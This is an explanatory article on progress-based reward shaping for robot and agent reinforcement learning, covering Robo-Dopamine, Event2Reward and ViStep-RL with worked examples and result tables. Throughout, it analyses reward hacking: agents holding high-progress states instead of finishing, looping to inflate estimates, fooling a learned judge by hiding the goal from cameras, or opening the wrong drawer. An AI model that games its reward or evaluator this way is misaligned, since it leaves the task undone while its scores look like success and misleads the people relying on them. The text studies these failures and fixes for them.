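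Correct hops also shrink earlier errors. If the estimate is 0.5 when the true value is 0.4, then after a correct hop of +0.5 the estimate is 0.75 and the true value is 0.7, so the error falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

Rounding to whole per cents causes a different problem. Suppose a judge that is perfect apart from rounding compares pictures 500 times during a task, with 0.002 of the work done between comparisons. At Φ = 0.2, each gain is 0.25 per cent of the remaining work, which rounds to zero. At Φ = 0.8, the same gain is 1 per cent of the remaining work and is counted, but an equal loss is 0.25 per cent of the work already done and rounds to zero. Tiny movements back and forth near the goal would therefore push the chained estimate up. Comparing pictures less often avoids this.

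Errors can still build up along the chain, so Robo-Dopamine adds two estimates that skip it. The start-anchored estimate compares the current picture with the start, where progress is 0, so the hop is itself the estimate. The goal-anchored estimate compares the current picture with the finished task, where progress is 1, and adds the negative hop to 1. (In these two names, "anchored" refers to a reference picture and not to a check of the real outcome.) The potential is the average of all three:

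Φ = (chained + start-anchored + goal-anchored) / 3.

If the three estimates are 0.62, 0.70 and 0.66, Φ is their average, 0.66. The next chained estimate starts from this average, so the two anchored estimates correct the chain at every step.

Additivity implies that the estimate shouldn't depend on how often the program compares pictures. The developers tested this by processing one recording at intervals of 10, 25, 50 and 100 frames, and the four progress curves largely coincided. This is encouraging, but a single recording can't establish that the judge is consistent in general.

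### What repeated loops can still do

A judge that underestimates setbacks still inflates the chained estimate. Suppose the arm repeatedly moves the peg from 0.4 progress to 0.7 and back. The judge correctly scores the forward move as +0.5 but scores the return as −0.2 instead of −0.43. On the first trip, the chained estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7, then falls only to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, although the peg is back at 0.4.

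The table shows the estimate each time the peg is back at 0.4. The first row adds a fixed gain of 0.30 and a fixed loss of 0.14, as a reward made of plain pairwise scores would. The last row shows the estimate if both anchored estimates are correct.

| Method | Start | 1 trip | 2 trips | 3 trips | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding plain scores | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 | none |
| Chaining hops | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
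| Averaging all three estimates | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The chained estimate levels off because the same positive hop adds less as the remaining distance shrinks, while the same negative hop removes more. If f is the size of the forward hop and b that of the backward hop, the limit is

f(1 − b) / (f + b − fb).

With f = 0.5 and b = 0.2, this gives a limit of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. With the correct b of 3/7, it gives 0.4, the true value. If the judge misses the setback altogether, b is 0 and the limit is 1.

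The same picture can now have a Φ of 0.40 or 0.46, depending on the history of the attempt. The rewards still telescope, so the agent can gain from this inflation only up to the limit.

The developers also describe an optional safeguard for unfamiliar situations. They observed that the start-anchored and goal-anchored estimates tend to agree in familiar states and to diverge in unfamiliar ones. The program divides the gap between the two by their average, giving a relative gap d, and multiplies the update of Φ by a confidence weight

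w = exp(−αd²).

With α = 20, the value listed for the simulated experiments, estimates of 0.58 and 0.62 give a weight of 0.91, and estimates of 0.5 and 0.7 give a weight of 0.11. When the weight is close to zero, Φ hardly changes. This stops an agent from gaining reward from a sudden overestimate in a strange state, but it can also hide a real loss of progress, for example if the peg lands in a position missing from the judge's training data. The weight also can't detect an error that both estimates share.

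### Why plain differences fail under discounting

With a potential in hand, the obvious reward is the change in it, Φ(next) − Φ(current). Most robot learners discount later rewards, and then the sum no longer collapses to the last value minus the first. Each Φ(s_t) after the start appears twice. As the end of one step it has the weight γ^(t−1), and as the start of the next it has the weight −γ^t. The two leave a remainder of γ^(t−1)(1 − γ)Φ(s_t), so the return of an endless episode is

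−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) Φ(s_t), summed over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The agent can't change the first term. The second is a weighted average of progress over the whole future, with the most weight on the near future. The reward therefore favours reaching a high progress value early and staying there, whether or not the agent finishes the task.

With discounting, an arm that never finishes its task can get a higher return than one that does. In an example with γ = 0.99, two arms start at Φ = 0. The first reaches 0.8 on its first step and never gets further, for a return of 0.8. The second reaches 0.3 on its first step and stays there until it completes the task on its fiftieth step, for a return of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.73. Without discounting, the returns would be 0.8 and 1.0. The real-robot experiments used γ = 0.98, which lowers the second arm's return to about 0.56.

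### Hold the peg or attempt the insertion

Risk gives the agent another reason to stop early. Suppose an arm has a peg at the mouth of the hole, with Φ = 0.8. It can hold the peg there forever or attempt the last push, which succeeds with probability 0.6. If the push fails, the peg rolls out of reach and Φ drops to 0. Holding never completes the task, so the arm should attempt the push.

With plain differences as the only reward, holding earns 0. The attempt earns 0.2 if it succeeds and −0.8 if it fails, an average of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.2, so the arm does better by holding. Discounting doesn't affect this result because the attempt takes a single step. The attempt loses reward on average because Φ measures the share of the work done, which is 0.8, while the chance of finishing is only 0.6. A success potential would be at most 0.6 here, and the attempt would then earn an average of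 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, the same as holding.

Robo-Dopamine's reward makes two changes. It multiplies the later potential by γ, and it adds an outcome reward of 1 for completing the task:

outcome reward + γΦ(next) − Φ(current).

With γ = 0.99, each step of holding now earns 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008. Holding forever earns a discounted total of −0.8, which gradually cancels the 0.8 the arm earned on its way up. The theorem requires the potential to be zero once the episode has ended, so the attempt earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.2, which is better than holding forever.

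The table shows the effects of the two changes separately. Its last column gives the lowest chance of success at which the arm should attempt the push.

| Reward | Holding | Attempting | Attempt if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Plain difference only | 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Plain difference and outcome reward | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Discounted difference and outcome reward | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

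Adding an outcome reward to the plain difference reverses the choice in this example, but an arm with a 30 per cent chance of success would still hold the peg. Only the discounted difference, with a potential of zero at the end, restores the gap of 0.6 between the two options and makes any chance of success worth taking. It also needs the outcome reward, because without it every course of action would total −0.8 and the arm would have no preference.

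### Results on real and simulated robots

The developers tested the system on eight real tasks, including fitting a block with four holes over four pegs, completing an electrical circuit, folding a towel and capping a pen. They compared three ways of training and measured sample efficiency as the number of attempts needed to reach 80 per cent of the final success rate.

| Training | Real success (8 tasks) | Attempts | Simulated success (10 tasks) | Attempts |
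|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying 50 demonstrations | 9.8% | – | 31.5% | – |
| Outcome reward | 68.0% | 183 | 79.9% | 560 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 95.2% | 150 | 81.0% | 395 |

Robo-Dopamine reached about 76 per cent success after 150 attempts, although the paper's summary gives 95 per cent for the same 150 attempts. With outcome rewards, success reached only about 54 per cent after 183 attempts.

On the real robots, both reinforcement-learning systems used the same learning algorithm, ConRFT, which trains the robot first on 20 to 30 demonstrations and then on its own attempts, while a person steps in to correct unsafe actions. It isn't clear that everything else was equal. The judge determines when a task is complete in Robo-Dopamine's runs, but the paper does not report what determined this in the baseline's runs or how often people stepped in under either reward. The claim that the system needs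 only one demonstration applies to adapting the judge, not to training the arm.

The simulated comparison is less informative. The appendix reports the 81 per cent for a policy called π₀ trained with ReinFlow, while the paper describes the outcome-reward baseline as PPO. If the learning algorithms differed, neither the 1.1-point gap nor the reduction in attempts measures the effect of the reward alone.

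The developers also removed parts of the system one at a time on three of the real tasks:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 85.0% |
| Chained estimate only | 70.0% |
| Start-anchored estimate only | 65.7% |
| Goal-anchored estimate only | 62.5% |
| No further training of the judge on the new task | 63.2% |
| No policy-invariant shaping | 41.3% |

The last row is the most direct evidence that the form of the reward matters. The developers report that this agent learned to reach good-enough states and stay in them, as the hold-or-attempt example predicts. They introduce the plain difference as a complete reward, with no outcome reward. If they tested it that way, the comparison changed the discounting and also removed the outcome reward, and that removal may account for much of the 43.7-point fall.

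The 85.0 per cent also can't come from the same tests as the 95.2 per cent, because if the full system averaged 85.0 on three of the eight tasks, it would have to average 101 per cent on the other five. The versions in this table presumably had less training or harder tests, so the differences between them are easier to interpret than their success rates.

In a further test, the developers changed the objects, layout or background of three tasks. Success rates fell by 8 to 19 per cent of their original values for arms trained with the progress reward, and by 50 to 60 per cent for arms that had copied demonstrations. No arm in this test was trained on outcome rewards, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the progress reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

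A later comparison by other researchers controls for more. *Event2Reward* tested Robo-Dopamine as a competitor on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks, using the same starting policy, learning algorithm and number of training steps with and without the progress reward. The simulator decided whether an attempt had succeeded. The success rates, averaged over five training runs per task, were:

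| LIBERO suite (10 tasks each) | Outcome reward | With Robo-Dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 36.8% | 36.7% |
| Object | 47.4% | 57.6% |
| Goal | 66.4% | 64.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 26.8% | 31.7% |

Only the gain on the Object suite clearly exceeds the variation between runs. But these runs tested a reduced version of the system that used only the start-anchored estimate, a change that lowered performance by 19.3 points in the developers' own test. The Goal suite results agree with the original simulated experiments, which used the same ten tasks and also found almost no difference in final success.

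### Success as declared by the judge

A real robot has no simulator to check whether the peg is in, so Robo-Dopamine counts an attempt as successful when its own progress estimate reaches 0.95, and gives the outcome reward of 1 at that moment. This lets the robot train without a person watching every attempt, but it changes what the theorem guarantees. The original reward now depends on the progress estimate, so the guarantee covers the policies that are best at getting that estimate to 0.95.

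Suppose the judge gives a score of 0.96 when the peg lies beside the hole and hides the hole from the cameras. The arm can put the peg in that position nine times out of ten but can insert it only six times out of ten. Hiding the hole is then the best policy under the outcome reward, with or without shaping. If the judge's estimates also rise steadily as the arm moves the peg there, shaping helps the arm learn the wrong behaviour faster.

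To test how well the judge recognizes success, the developers recorded 60 attempts at each of three tasks (stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk), divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. The 8-billion-parameter judge classified 92.8 per cent correctly with several cameras and 83.9 per cent with one. OpenAI's GPT-5 also reached 83.9 per cent, and general models often misclassified near misses as successes. However, the test used a different rule from the one used in training. It counted an attempt as a success if the judge's final estimate was above 0.8 and its average estimate over the last third was above 0.6.

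The training rule has a higher threshold but needs only one estimate to cross it, so a brief error can trigger it. If the judge wrongly gave 0.95 or more on one picture in 1,000, independently, the rule would count about 18 per cent of failed 200-picture attempts as successes. Repeated loops can also produce a false success if the program uses only the chained estimate. If an arm repeatedly moved a peg from 0.4 to 0.7 and back, and the judge missed every setback, the estimates after the first four insertions would be 0.70, 0.85, 0.93 and 0.96, and the fourth would count as a success. Averaging the chained estimate with the two anchored estimates prevents this as long as both anchored estimates stay near 0.7, because the average then can't exceed about 0.8.

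An arm that exploits the judge might not look like a failure during training. Zhang and colleagues point out that better policy performance doesn't by itself show that a reward measures progress accurately. The high success rates on the real tasks suggest that the judge was accurate enough for those tasks, but they don't show that it would be for a task in which a failure looks almost the same as a success.

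### What happens on the last step

The guarantee also requires a terminal potential of zero. Robo-Dopamine's proof assumes the episode runs forever, so the final term γ^T Φ(s_T) vanishes, and the reward formula has no separate rule for the last step. Because real attempts end, applying the formula unchanged leaves the final estimate in the total.

This does little harm for successes. Every declared success ends with Φ between 0.95 and 1, so each one earns nearly the same extra amount, as if the outcome reward were about 2 instead of 1. Failures can end at any estimate below 0.95, so the extra amount can vary much more among them.

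In the earlier peg example, the arm is at a potential of 0.8. If one step remains before the time limit and a push has a 0.3 chance of success, the better action depends on whether a rule sets the terminal potential to zero. Without that rule, and with γ = 0.99, holding the peg earns −0.008, while pushing earns an expected 0.3 × (1 + 0.99) − 0.8, or about −0.20. The arm should therefore hold the peg until time runs out, and it should push only if its chance of success is above about 40 per cent. With the rule, holding earns −0.8 and pushing earns an expected −0.5, so the arm should push.

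Some learning programs treat a time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward that would have followed. If that estimate is accurate, it includes the later loss of the 0.8 and cancels the advantage of waiting. Writing the rule into the reward is safer. *Event2Reward* does this by setting the next potential to zero both when a task ends and when time runs out.

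## Event2Reward: whether a progress model notices lost progress

A progress reward can penalize a setback only if the model assigns a lower value to the state that follows. Many progress models learn from successful demonstrations with time as the label, where the task is always closer to completion a second later. *Event2Reward*, a system that researchers at Peking University and JD Explore Academy presented in October 2026, also learns from robots that get stuck, drop things and recover.

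### What a model learns from the clock

Suppose a robot has to lift a cup from a table onto a shelf. In a ten-second demonstration, the frame at 6 seconds is labeled 0.6 and the frame at 8 seconds is labeled 0.8. In a later attempt, the cup slips at 6 seconds and falls back onto the table, but the arm continues to the shelf with an empty gripper. If the model has learned to judge progress by the arm's position, its estimate still rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the robot receives a reward of +0.2 for the two seconds in which it lost the cup. If true progress fell to 0.1, the reward should have been −0.5.

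The rewards still telescope, but if the estimate starts at 0, they add up to the predicted 0.8 instead of the true 0.1. A terminal potential of zero would correct the total, but the drop would still earn +0.2.

*UR-VC* (2026) points out another fault in time labels: the same state gets different labels in different videos. If one demonstrator grasps the cup 3 seconds into a 10-second video and another pauses for 10 seconds first, the labels for the grasp are 0.3 and 0.65. UR-VC therefore combines the labels of similar states from many episodes. A folded cloth that has slipped open can then get a low label if similar states occurred early in other episodes.

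Some designers instead play demonstrations backwards to create setbacks with known labels, but a reversed video shows the gripper carrying the cup back down to the table, not the cup falling. Labelling whole attempts as successes or failures doesn't solve the problem either, because a successful attempt may include a drop and a failed one may include progress.

### Learning from events

It is hard to say how much progress remains after a cup falls, but there is clearly less than before. Event2Reward learns from comparisons of this kind, based on four types of event:

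| Event | What happens | What the estimate should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | The task stops advancing for a while | Stay within 0.02 of its earlier value |
| Regression and recovery | The robot loses a result and later restores it | Be at least 0.1 lower during the loss than before and after it |
| No further progress | The task never advances beyond a certain point | Not exceed its value at that point |
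| Unrecovered regression | The robot loses a result for good | Be at least 0.1 lower than before the loss |

Training penalizes the square of any violation. Suppose the estimate is 0.60 before the drop and 0.55 once the robot has picked the cup up again. While the cup is on the table, the estimate should be at most 0.45. An estimate of 0.50 incurs a penalty of 0.05², or 0.0025, and an estimate of 0.30 incurs none. (The required gap is smaller when the estimates are close to zero.)

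The gap of 0.1 is a training setting and doesn't measure how much progress was lost. A model that lowers its estimate from 0.9 to 0.8 satisfies the rule even if almost all the work is lost. The penalty for the drop is then too small, but this doesn't create a loop that yields net reward.

Successful attempts without such events keep their time labels, which give the estimates a scale. The developers collected about 100,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592, nearly two thirds of them failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol marked the events, and people independently annotated every kept recording. In one group of 8,146 recordings, the model and the annotators agreed on the main type of event 88 per cent of the time, and other reviewers examined the disagreements.

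To test the two kinds of training separately, the developers took one model trained on time labels, trained copies of it further in different ways, and used each as the potential for four long simulated tasks. The table also shows how often the estimate was lower after a permanent loss than before it, and how widely the estimates ranged within an attempt.

| Further training | Lower after a loss | Average range | Final success |
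|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels | 41.6% | 0.59 | 46.1% |
| Time labels and comparisons of whole attempts | 48.6% | 0.57 | 46.9% |
| Events only | 58.9% | 0.002 | 17.9% |
| Time labels and events | 54.5% | 0.51 | 74.7% |

An agent with only the outcome reward reached 27.1 per cent. The model trained on whole attempts distinguished successes from failures about 95 per cent of the time, but this accuracy hardly made it a better potential. The model trained only on events often ranked states in the right order but gave them all values between about 0.001 and 0.005, so its agent received almost no progress reward. That agent should have performed like the one with only the outcome reward, so the difference between its 17.9 per cent and the other's 27.1 per cent gives an idea of how much results vary by chance.

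Even the combined model lowered its estimate in only 54.5 per cent of the comparisons after a loss. It may have helped partly by not rewarding stalls. The full system's training included more than twice as many examples of stalls and missing progress as of lost progress.

### From the estimate to the reward

The full system freezes the model before the robot starts learning and uses its estimate as the potential Φ:

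environment reward + β[γΦ(next) − Φ(current)].

The environment reward is the outcome reward, and β, the weight of the progress reward, is 1. The potential is zero in absorbing terminal states, where an episode has ended for good.

The policies choose several actions at once, five in simulation and 25 in some real tasks. The program estimates progress only before and after such a chunk. For a chunk of k steps, the reward is

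environment reward during the chunk + β[γᵏΦ(after) − Φ(before)].

The exponent is necessary because the learner discounts everything after the chunk by γ^k, and the intermediate values cancel only if the reward uses the same factor. With γ = 0.999, a robot that stays at Φ = 0.8 for a 25-step chunk loses about 0.02. If the formula used γ only once, the robot would lose 0.0008, and the return would again favour staying in states with high estimates. A drop and recovery within a single chunk do not affect the progress reward, which is a drawback of using chunks.

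The potential is also zero after a timeout, and in simulation the learner adds no estimate of later rewards then. If it did, it would subtract the final potential a second time, because shaping already lowers the expected later rewards by Φ.

### Results in simulation and on real robots

The developers tested Event2Reward on the 40 LIBERO tasks on which they also tested Robo-Dopamine. They trained a general robot policy on one demonstration per task and froze it, and reinforcement learning then added small corrections to its actions. The main competitor was *Robometer* (2026), a judge trained on time labels, success labels and comparisons of whole attempts. Both judges received the same 200 example attempts for each suite of ten tasks. The success rates, averaged over five runs per task, were:

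| LIBERO suite | Outcome reward | With Robometer | With Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 36.8% | 34.0% | 46.9% |
| Object | 47.4% | 60.6% | 72.2% |
| Goal | 66.4% | 56.4% | 76.3% |
| LIBERO-10 | 26.8% | 40.9% | 54.6% |

Event2Reward beat the outcome reward by an average of 18.2 points. It also beat Robo-Dopamine in every suite, although Robo-Dopamine had only one demonstration per task to adapt to.

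The large collection of failures may matter less than failures on the target task. When the developers skipped the training stage that used the collection, success on the Object suite fell only from 72.2 to 70.1 per cent, well within the variation between runs. Both versions learned from 125 imperfect or failed attempts at the Object tasks.

The developers compared the rewards on real robot arms after 30 minutes of training on six tasks. Each result comes from three training runs per task, with 20 test attempts per run.

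| Real tasks | Outcome reward | With Robometer | With Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a plug, a memory module and a network cable | 23.3% | 37.8% | 60.0% |
| Stacking bowls, pressing buttons and serving vegetables | 66.7% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

Event2Reward learned each task from five successful and five imperfect attempts, and annotating the imperfect ones took about a minute per task. A person judged whether each attempt had succeeded, so, unlike in Robo-Dopamine's training, the outcome reward didn't depend on the progress model.

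### How well other models notice setbacks

The November 2026 survey by Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including Robometer and several other models trained on time labels, but not Event2Reward. The test videos show learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot. Annotators divided each task into parts and marked when the robot completed a part, failed at it or undid it. A program turned these marks into a progress score for every moment. The score falls when an attempt fails or the robot undoes a completed part.

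Liang and colleagues then checked whether each model's estimate moved in the same direction as this score from one second to the next. The score fell in 1,702 of 17,381 changes, so about 10 per cent of falls reported at random would be correct. The table shows some of the results for a single camera. The first column shows how closely the estimates follow elapsed time in successful attempts, where 1 is a perfect match.

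| Model | Match with time | Falls caught | Reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0% | – |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 26% | 18% |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.46 | 51% | 15% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 27% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.93 | 24% | 70% |

Across 131 attempts with lost or missing progress, nearly two thirds of the evaluators gave estimates that mostly followed elapsed time. Robometer's estimates followed time more closely than the score in 75 per cent of the attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol's did so in 39 per cent. However, the gap between the estimates' correlations with time and with the score was small, with a median of at most 0.05 for every evaluator.

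Detection also depends on the type of setback. The Robometer paper shows examples in which the model's estimate decreases sharply after a drop or a spill, and uses such decreases to detect failures. In the survey's tests, Robometer detected 55 per cent of the falls in which the robot lost a finished result, about twice its overall rate, but there were only 66 such falls, from seven attempts. Half of all falls marked the end of a failed attempt, which is less conspicuous than a drop or a spill.

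The models had particular trouble noticing lost progress when an object was put in the wrong place. After such a placement, the general-purpose models reported a fall in progress about as often as at any other time, and no specialized model detected more than half of these falls. Unlike a dropped cup, a cup placed neatly in the wrong box looks like success unless the model checks the instruction.

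Training on real failures doesn't guarantee that a model will detect them. VLAC-Cut learned from recordings with failures and recoveries, and it had the best balance of detections and false alarms among the specialized models with one camera. Yet it detected only 15 per cent of the cases where a finished result was lost. When a robot knocked over the shelf it was putting books on, VLAC-Cut's estimate ended higher than before.

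### Wrong estimates as a potential: slower learning

If the agent also receives the outcome reward and the terminal potential is zero, poor estimates can delay learning but don't change the optimal policy. On LIBERO's Goal suite, for example, agents with only the outcome reward first reached an average success rate of 50 per cent after about 107,000 steps, while those with Robometer as the potential needed 162,000. When training time is fixed, such a delay can't be distinguished from a worse policy.

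In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested how wrong a potential can be. They showed a small vision-language model pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair was closer to the goal. They then fitted a potential to the answers, limited it to between 0 and 0.9, and set it to zero at the end of each episode. When they updated the potential, they also recomputed the stored rewards.

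On seven simulated tasks, between 48 and 75 per cent of the answers were correct, while always choosing the same picture would have scored 49.5 per cent. One of the two models, Ovis2, chose the second picture at least 80 per cent of the time. The agents still learned faster than with the task's own reward alone, though only slightly on the two tasks where the answers were no better than chance.

In a door-opening task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 agents at each level. More accurate answers led to faster learning. When every answer was wrong, the potential steered agents away from the goal, and they started more slowly than unshaped agents. They still learned the task and eventually did better than the unshaped agents. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential may have made the agents explore more.

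### Predicted progress as the reward: a different objective

Müller and Kudenko also added a learned score directly to the task's reward at every step, following the earlier method RL-VLM-F. This worked about as well as shaping on two of five tasks, but on the other three it interfered with learning a good policy. The agent receives the score for being in a state, so it can gain by staying where the score is too high, even though it also receives the real reward.

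The problem can be worse if predicted progress is the only reward. In the cup example, the model rates an empty gripper at the shelf at 0.8. Suppose the robot can either bring an empty gripper there every time or carry the cup and succeed 60 per cent of the time. When it carries the cup, the model's estimate is 1 after a success and 0.3 after a failure. If the reward is the change in the estimate and the final estimate counts, the empty gripper earns 0.8, while carrying the cup earns an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. The best policy under this reward is to leave the cup behind, and further training only makes the robot better at that. With an outcome reward and a terminal potential of zero, the empty gripper earns 0 and carrying the cup earns an average of 0.6.

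*SOLE-R1* (2026) trained robots only on predicted progress. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini estimated progress, most failures occurred because the robot found ways to raise the estimate without completing the task. SOLE-R1's own model, built for judging robots, identified failed attempts more often, but its rewards were sometimes too flat or noisy to learn from.

Using the formula from the 1999 theorem doesn't prevent this if there is no other reward. *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) trains a progress model on the timing of expert videos and defines the whole reward as γΦ(next) − Φ(current). The theorem, which the paper cites as a guarantee, only preserves the best policies of an original reward, and here there is none. If the terminal potential were set to zero, every policy would earn the same total. Otherwise, the agent's objective is to end with a high estimate.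 This can still work if the estimate is highest when the task is complete, and ProgAgent succeeded in 73 to 99 per cent of attempts on three simulated tasks.

In simulation, designers can sometimes correct the objective itself. *CriticHack*, which found that training with Robometer as the reward made a robot open the wrong drawer more often, also tested a fix. Before scoring the final scene, the program renders it again with the objects that the instruction doesn't mention back in their original positions, so moving the wrong object earns no reward. In a stacking task, three training runs with this reward ended with no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever an unmentioned object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

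## ViStep-RL: paying for the change in progress or for progress held

Models that estimate progress from video often miss a dropped or misplaced object. In some tasks, a program can check every intermediate result, so progress doesn't have to be estimated. ViStep-RL, which Chen and colleagues presented in November 2026, uses such checks to train agents that gather information from a series of images. The experiments also compare rewarding the change in a potential at each step with rewarding its value at each step.

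### A graph of checked subgoals

In one task, the agent reads the text in three photographs, one at a time, and then has to name the photograph that contained a particular word. When it moves to the next photograph, the previous one disappears from the model's input, along with everything the agent read in it. The agent can then retrieve only what it saved to a memory, by searching that memory.

The training program divides this task into eight subgoals: reading three pieces of text, storing three records, retrieving them and answering. It arranges them in a graph, where an arrow from one subgoal to another means the second relies on evidence from the first. The agent never sees this graph. A subgoal counts as verified only if its evidence is valid and all its prerequisites hold. For a stored record, the program checks the text, the image it came from and the tool call that produced it.

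With N subgoals of equal weight, the potential is

Φ = (number of verified subgoals) / N.

Every other subgoal is a prerequisite of the answer, so Φ reaches 1 only when the agent has answered correctly and all the evidence is valid. Chen and colleagues call this strict completion. When they corrupted the stored records in a test of 200 tasks, the agent still answered seven correctly but strictly completed none.

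These checks are possible because the tasks come from labeled image collections, so the program has the correct text or number in advance. Without such labels, a designer would have to estimate progress instead.

### The reward for a step

The reward for an action is

Φ(after) − Φ(before) − e/N,

where e is 1 if the action was an error and 0 otherwise. Errors include failed tool calls, actions in the wrong format and wrong answers. An error therefore costs as much as an average subgoal earns.

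Suppose an agent has to add two prices that appear in different images. The task has five subgoals, each worth 0.2: reading the first price, storing it, reading the second price, adding the two, and answering. After adding the prices, the agent overwrites the stored record with a wrong number and then restores it. The last two columns show the agent's reward, excluding any penalty for errors, when the reward is the change in Φ and when it is the current value of Φ.

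| Action | Φ after | Reward for the change | Reward for the current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the first price | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stores it | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| Reads the second price | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| Adds the two | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.8 |
| Overwrites the record | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Restores the record | 0.8 | +0.4 | 0.8 |
| Answers | 1.0 | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 4.2 |

The agent loses 0.4 when it overwrites the record, because the addition relies on the record and both subgoals fail. If the program checked each subgoal separately, the addition would keep its credit even though one of its numbers had no valid source. Restoring the record satisfies both subgoals again and returns the 0.4, for a net reward of zero. If the program treats the overwrite as an error, the agent also loses 0.2 that it can't recover.

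When the reward at each step is the current value of Φ, the same mistake increases the agent's total reward. Without the mistake, the attempt would total 3.0. Damaging and repairing the record adds two steps, with rewards of 0.4 and 0.8.

The changes in progress telescope because ViStep-RL sums rewards without discounting. With discounting, plain differences would partly reward holding progress, as in *Robo-Dopamine*'s analysis.

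During training, the potential also includes some credit for searches. If a task needs three records and a search returns one of them, the agent gets a third of the retrieval subgoal's share, even if the program hasn't verified the record yet. This extra credit made a small difference. Agents trained with it completed 129 of 500 test tasks, compared with 122 for agents trained without it.

ViStep-RL has no separate outcome reward, since the answer is one of the subgoals. Only a complete attempt without errors can earn the maximum total of 1, but an incomplete attempt can still earn up to 1 − 1/N, or 0.8 in the price example. The 1999 theorem doesn't cover this reward, because there is no original reward to preserve and different endings have different potentials.

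An agent that is unsure of the answer may therefore do better to keep its current progress than to answer, like the arm that holds its peg at the mouth of the hole. At Φ = 0.8, a right answer brings a reward of 0.2 and a wrong one a penalty of 0.2. If there is no penalty for leaving the question unanswered, the agent should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50 per cent. An agent can also have a high average return without completing many tasks. The tasks in the main test have about 11 subgoals on average, and with 11 subgoals an agent that never finishes can still average a return of 0.91.

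### Why holding evidence can earn more than finishing

Suppose the agent in the price example has reached Φ = 0.8, has ten actions left, and will end the episode by answering. If the reward at each step is the current value of Φ, answering now earns 1, while doing nothing earns 0.8 per step, or 8 in total. With 30 actions left, doing nothing earns 24. Answering with the very last action would earn slightly more than never answering, but an agent that waits that long can easily run out of actions. If the reward is instead the change in Φ, answering earns 0.2 and waiting earns 0, however many actions are left.

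The problem is smaller if the episode always runs to a fixed length. A finished agent then keeps earning 1 per step instead of 0.8, so it should answer as soon as it can. Even so, the total can rank a failure above a success. Chen and colleagues prove this by comparing two attempts of T steps. In the failed attempt, the agent has everything except the answer after one step and then holds it, for a total of T(1 − 1/N). In the successful attempt, it advances at a steady rate and finishes on the last step, for a total of

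1/T + 2/T + … + 1 = (T + 1)/2.

The failure leads by

[T(1 − 2/N) − 1] / 2.

With five subgoals, the failure leads by 2.5 after 10 steps and by 8.5 after 30. No real agent could collect all the evidence in one step, but the same effect favours any agent that gathers most of it early and then stops. Rewarding changes in progress gives the failure 0.8 and the success 1, regardless of the number of steps.

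Designers of other systems have run into this problem too. In *Fiatlux* (2026), a simulated humanoid robot has to climb a ladder and replace a light bulb. The robot is rewarded for the change in its progress, and it gets the bonus for inserting the new bulb only once. A bonus for every step the bulb stayed in place would reward the robot for letting the time run out instead of finishing the job. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model wrote a reward function for the key-and-door grid world. Its first version gave the agent 0.01 for every step on which it held the key, and the final version dropped this bonus. In research on learning from demonstrations, *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the general effect survival bias. If rewards are never negative, an agent may loop instead of completing the task.

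Rewarding a model for every step's score can greatly reduce its accuracy. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* reports experiments on padded reasoning in which a small language model solved 30.6 per cent of a set of mathematics problems after training with a reward only for correct answers. When it also received a judge's score for every step, its accuracy was 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training data. When it received the differences between neighbouring scores instead, its accuracy was 30.7 per cent. Using differences prevented the drop, but improved very little on rewarding correct answers alone.

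### The comparison with a 3-billion-parameter model

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that takes images and text. All versions started from the same model, had the same amount of training, and differed only in the progress part of the reward. The table shows strict completion and, for the larger set, the share of all subgoals that the agents achieved.

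| Progress reward | Completed, 500 tasks | Subgoals achieved, 500 tasks | Completed, 200 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current value of Φ | 22.6% | 49.4% | 12.0% |
| None | 23.8% | 54.1% | 12.5% |
| Change in Φ | 25.8% | 51.8% | 15.5% |

On the 500 tasks, rewarding changes beat rewarding the current value by 3.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.0 to 5.6 points. On the held-out tasks, the gap was 3.5 points. The interval accounts for the choice of test tasks but not for variation between training runs, so another run could give a different result.

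The evidence that the progress reward helped at all is weaker. Removing it lowered completion by 2.0 points, or 10 of 500 tasks, and Chen and colleagues give no interval for this gap. On the held-out tasks, the gap is 6 of 200. The agent without a progress reward also achieved more of the subgoals on the larger set, even though the reward is meant to encourage achieving them.

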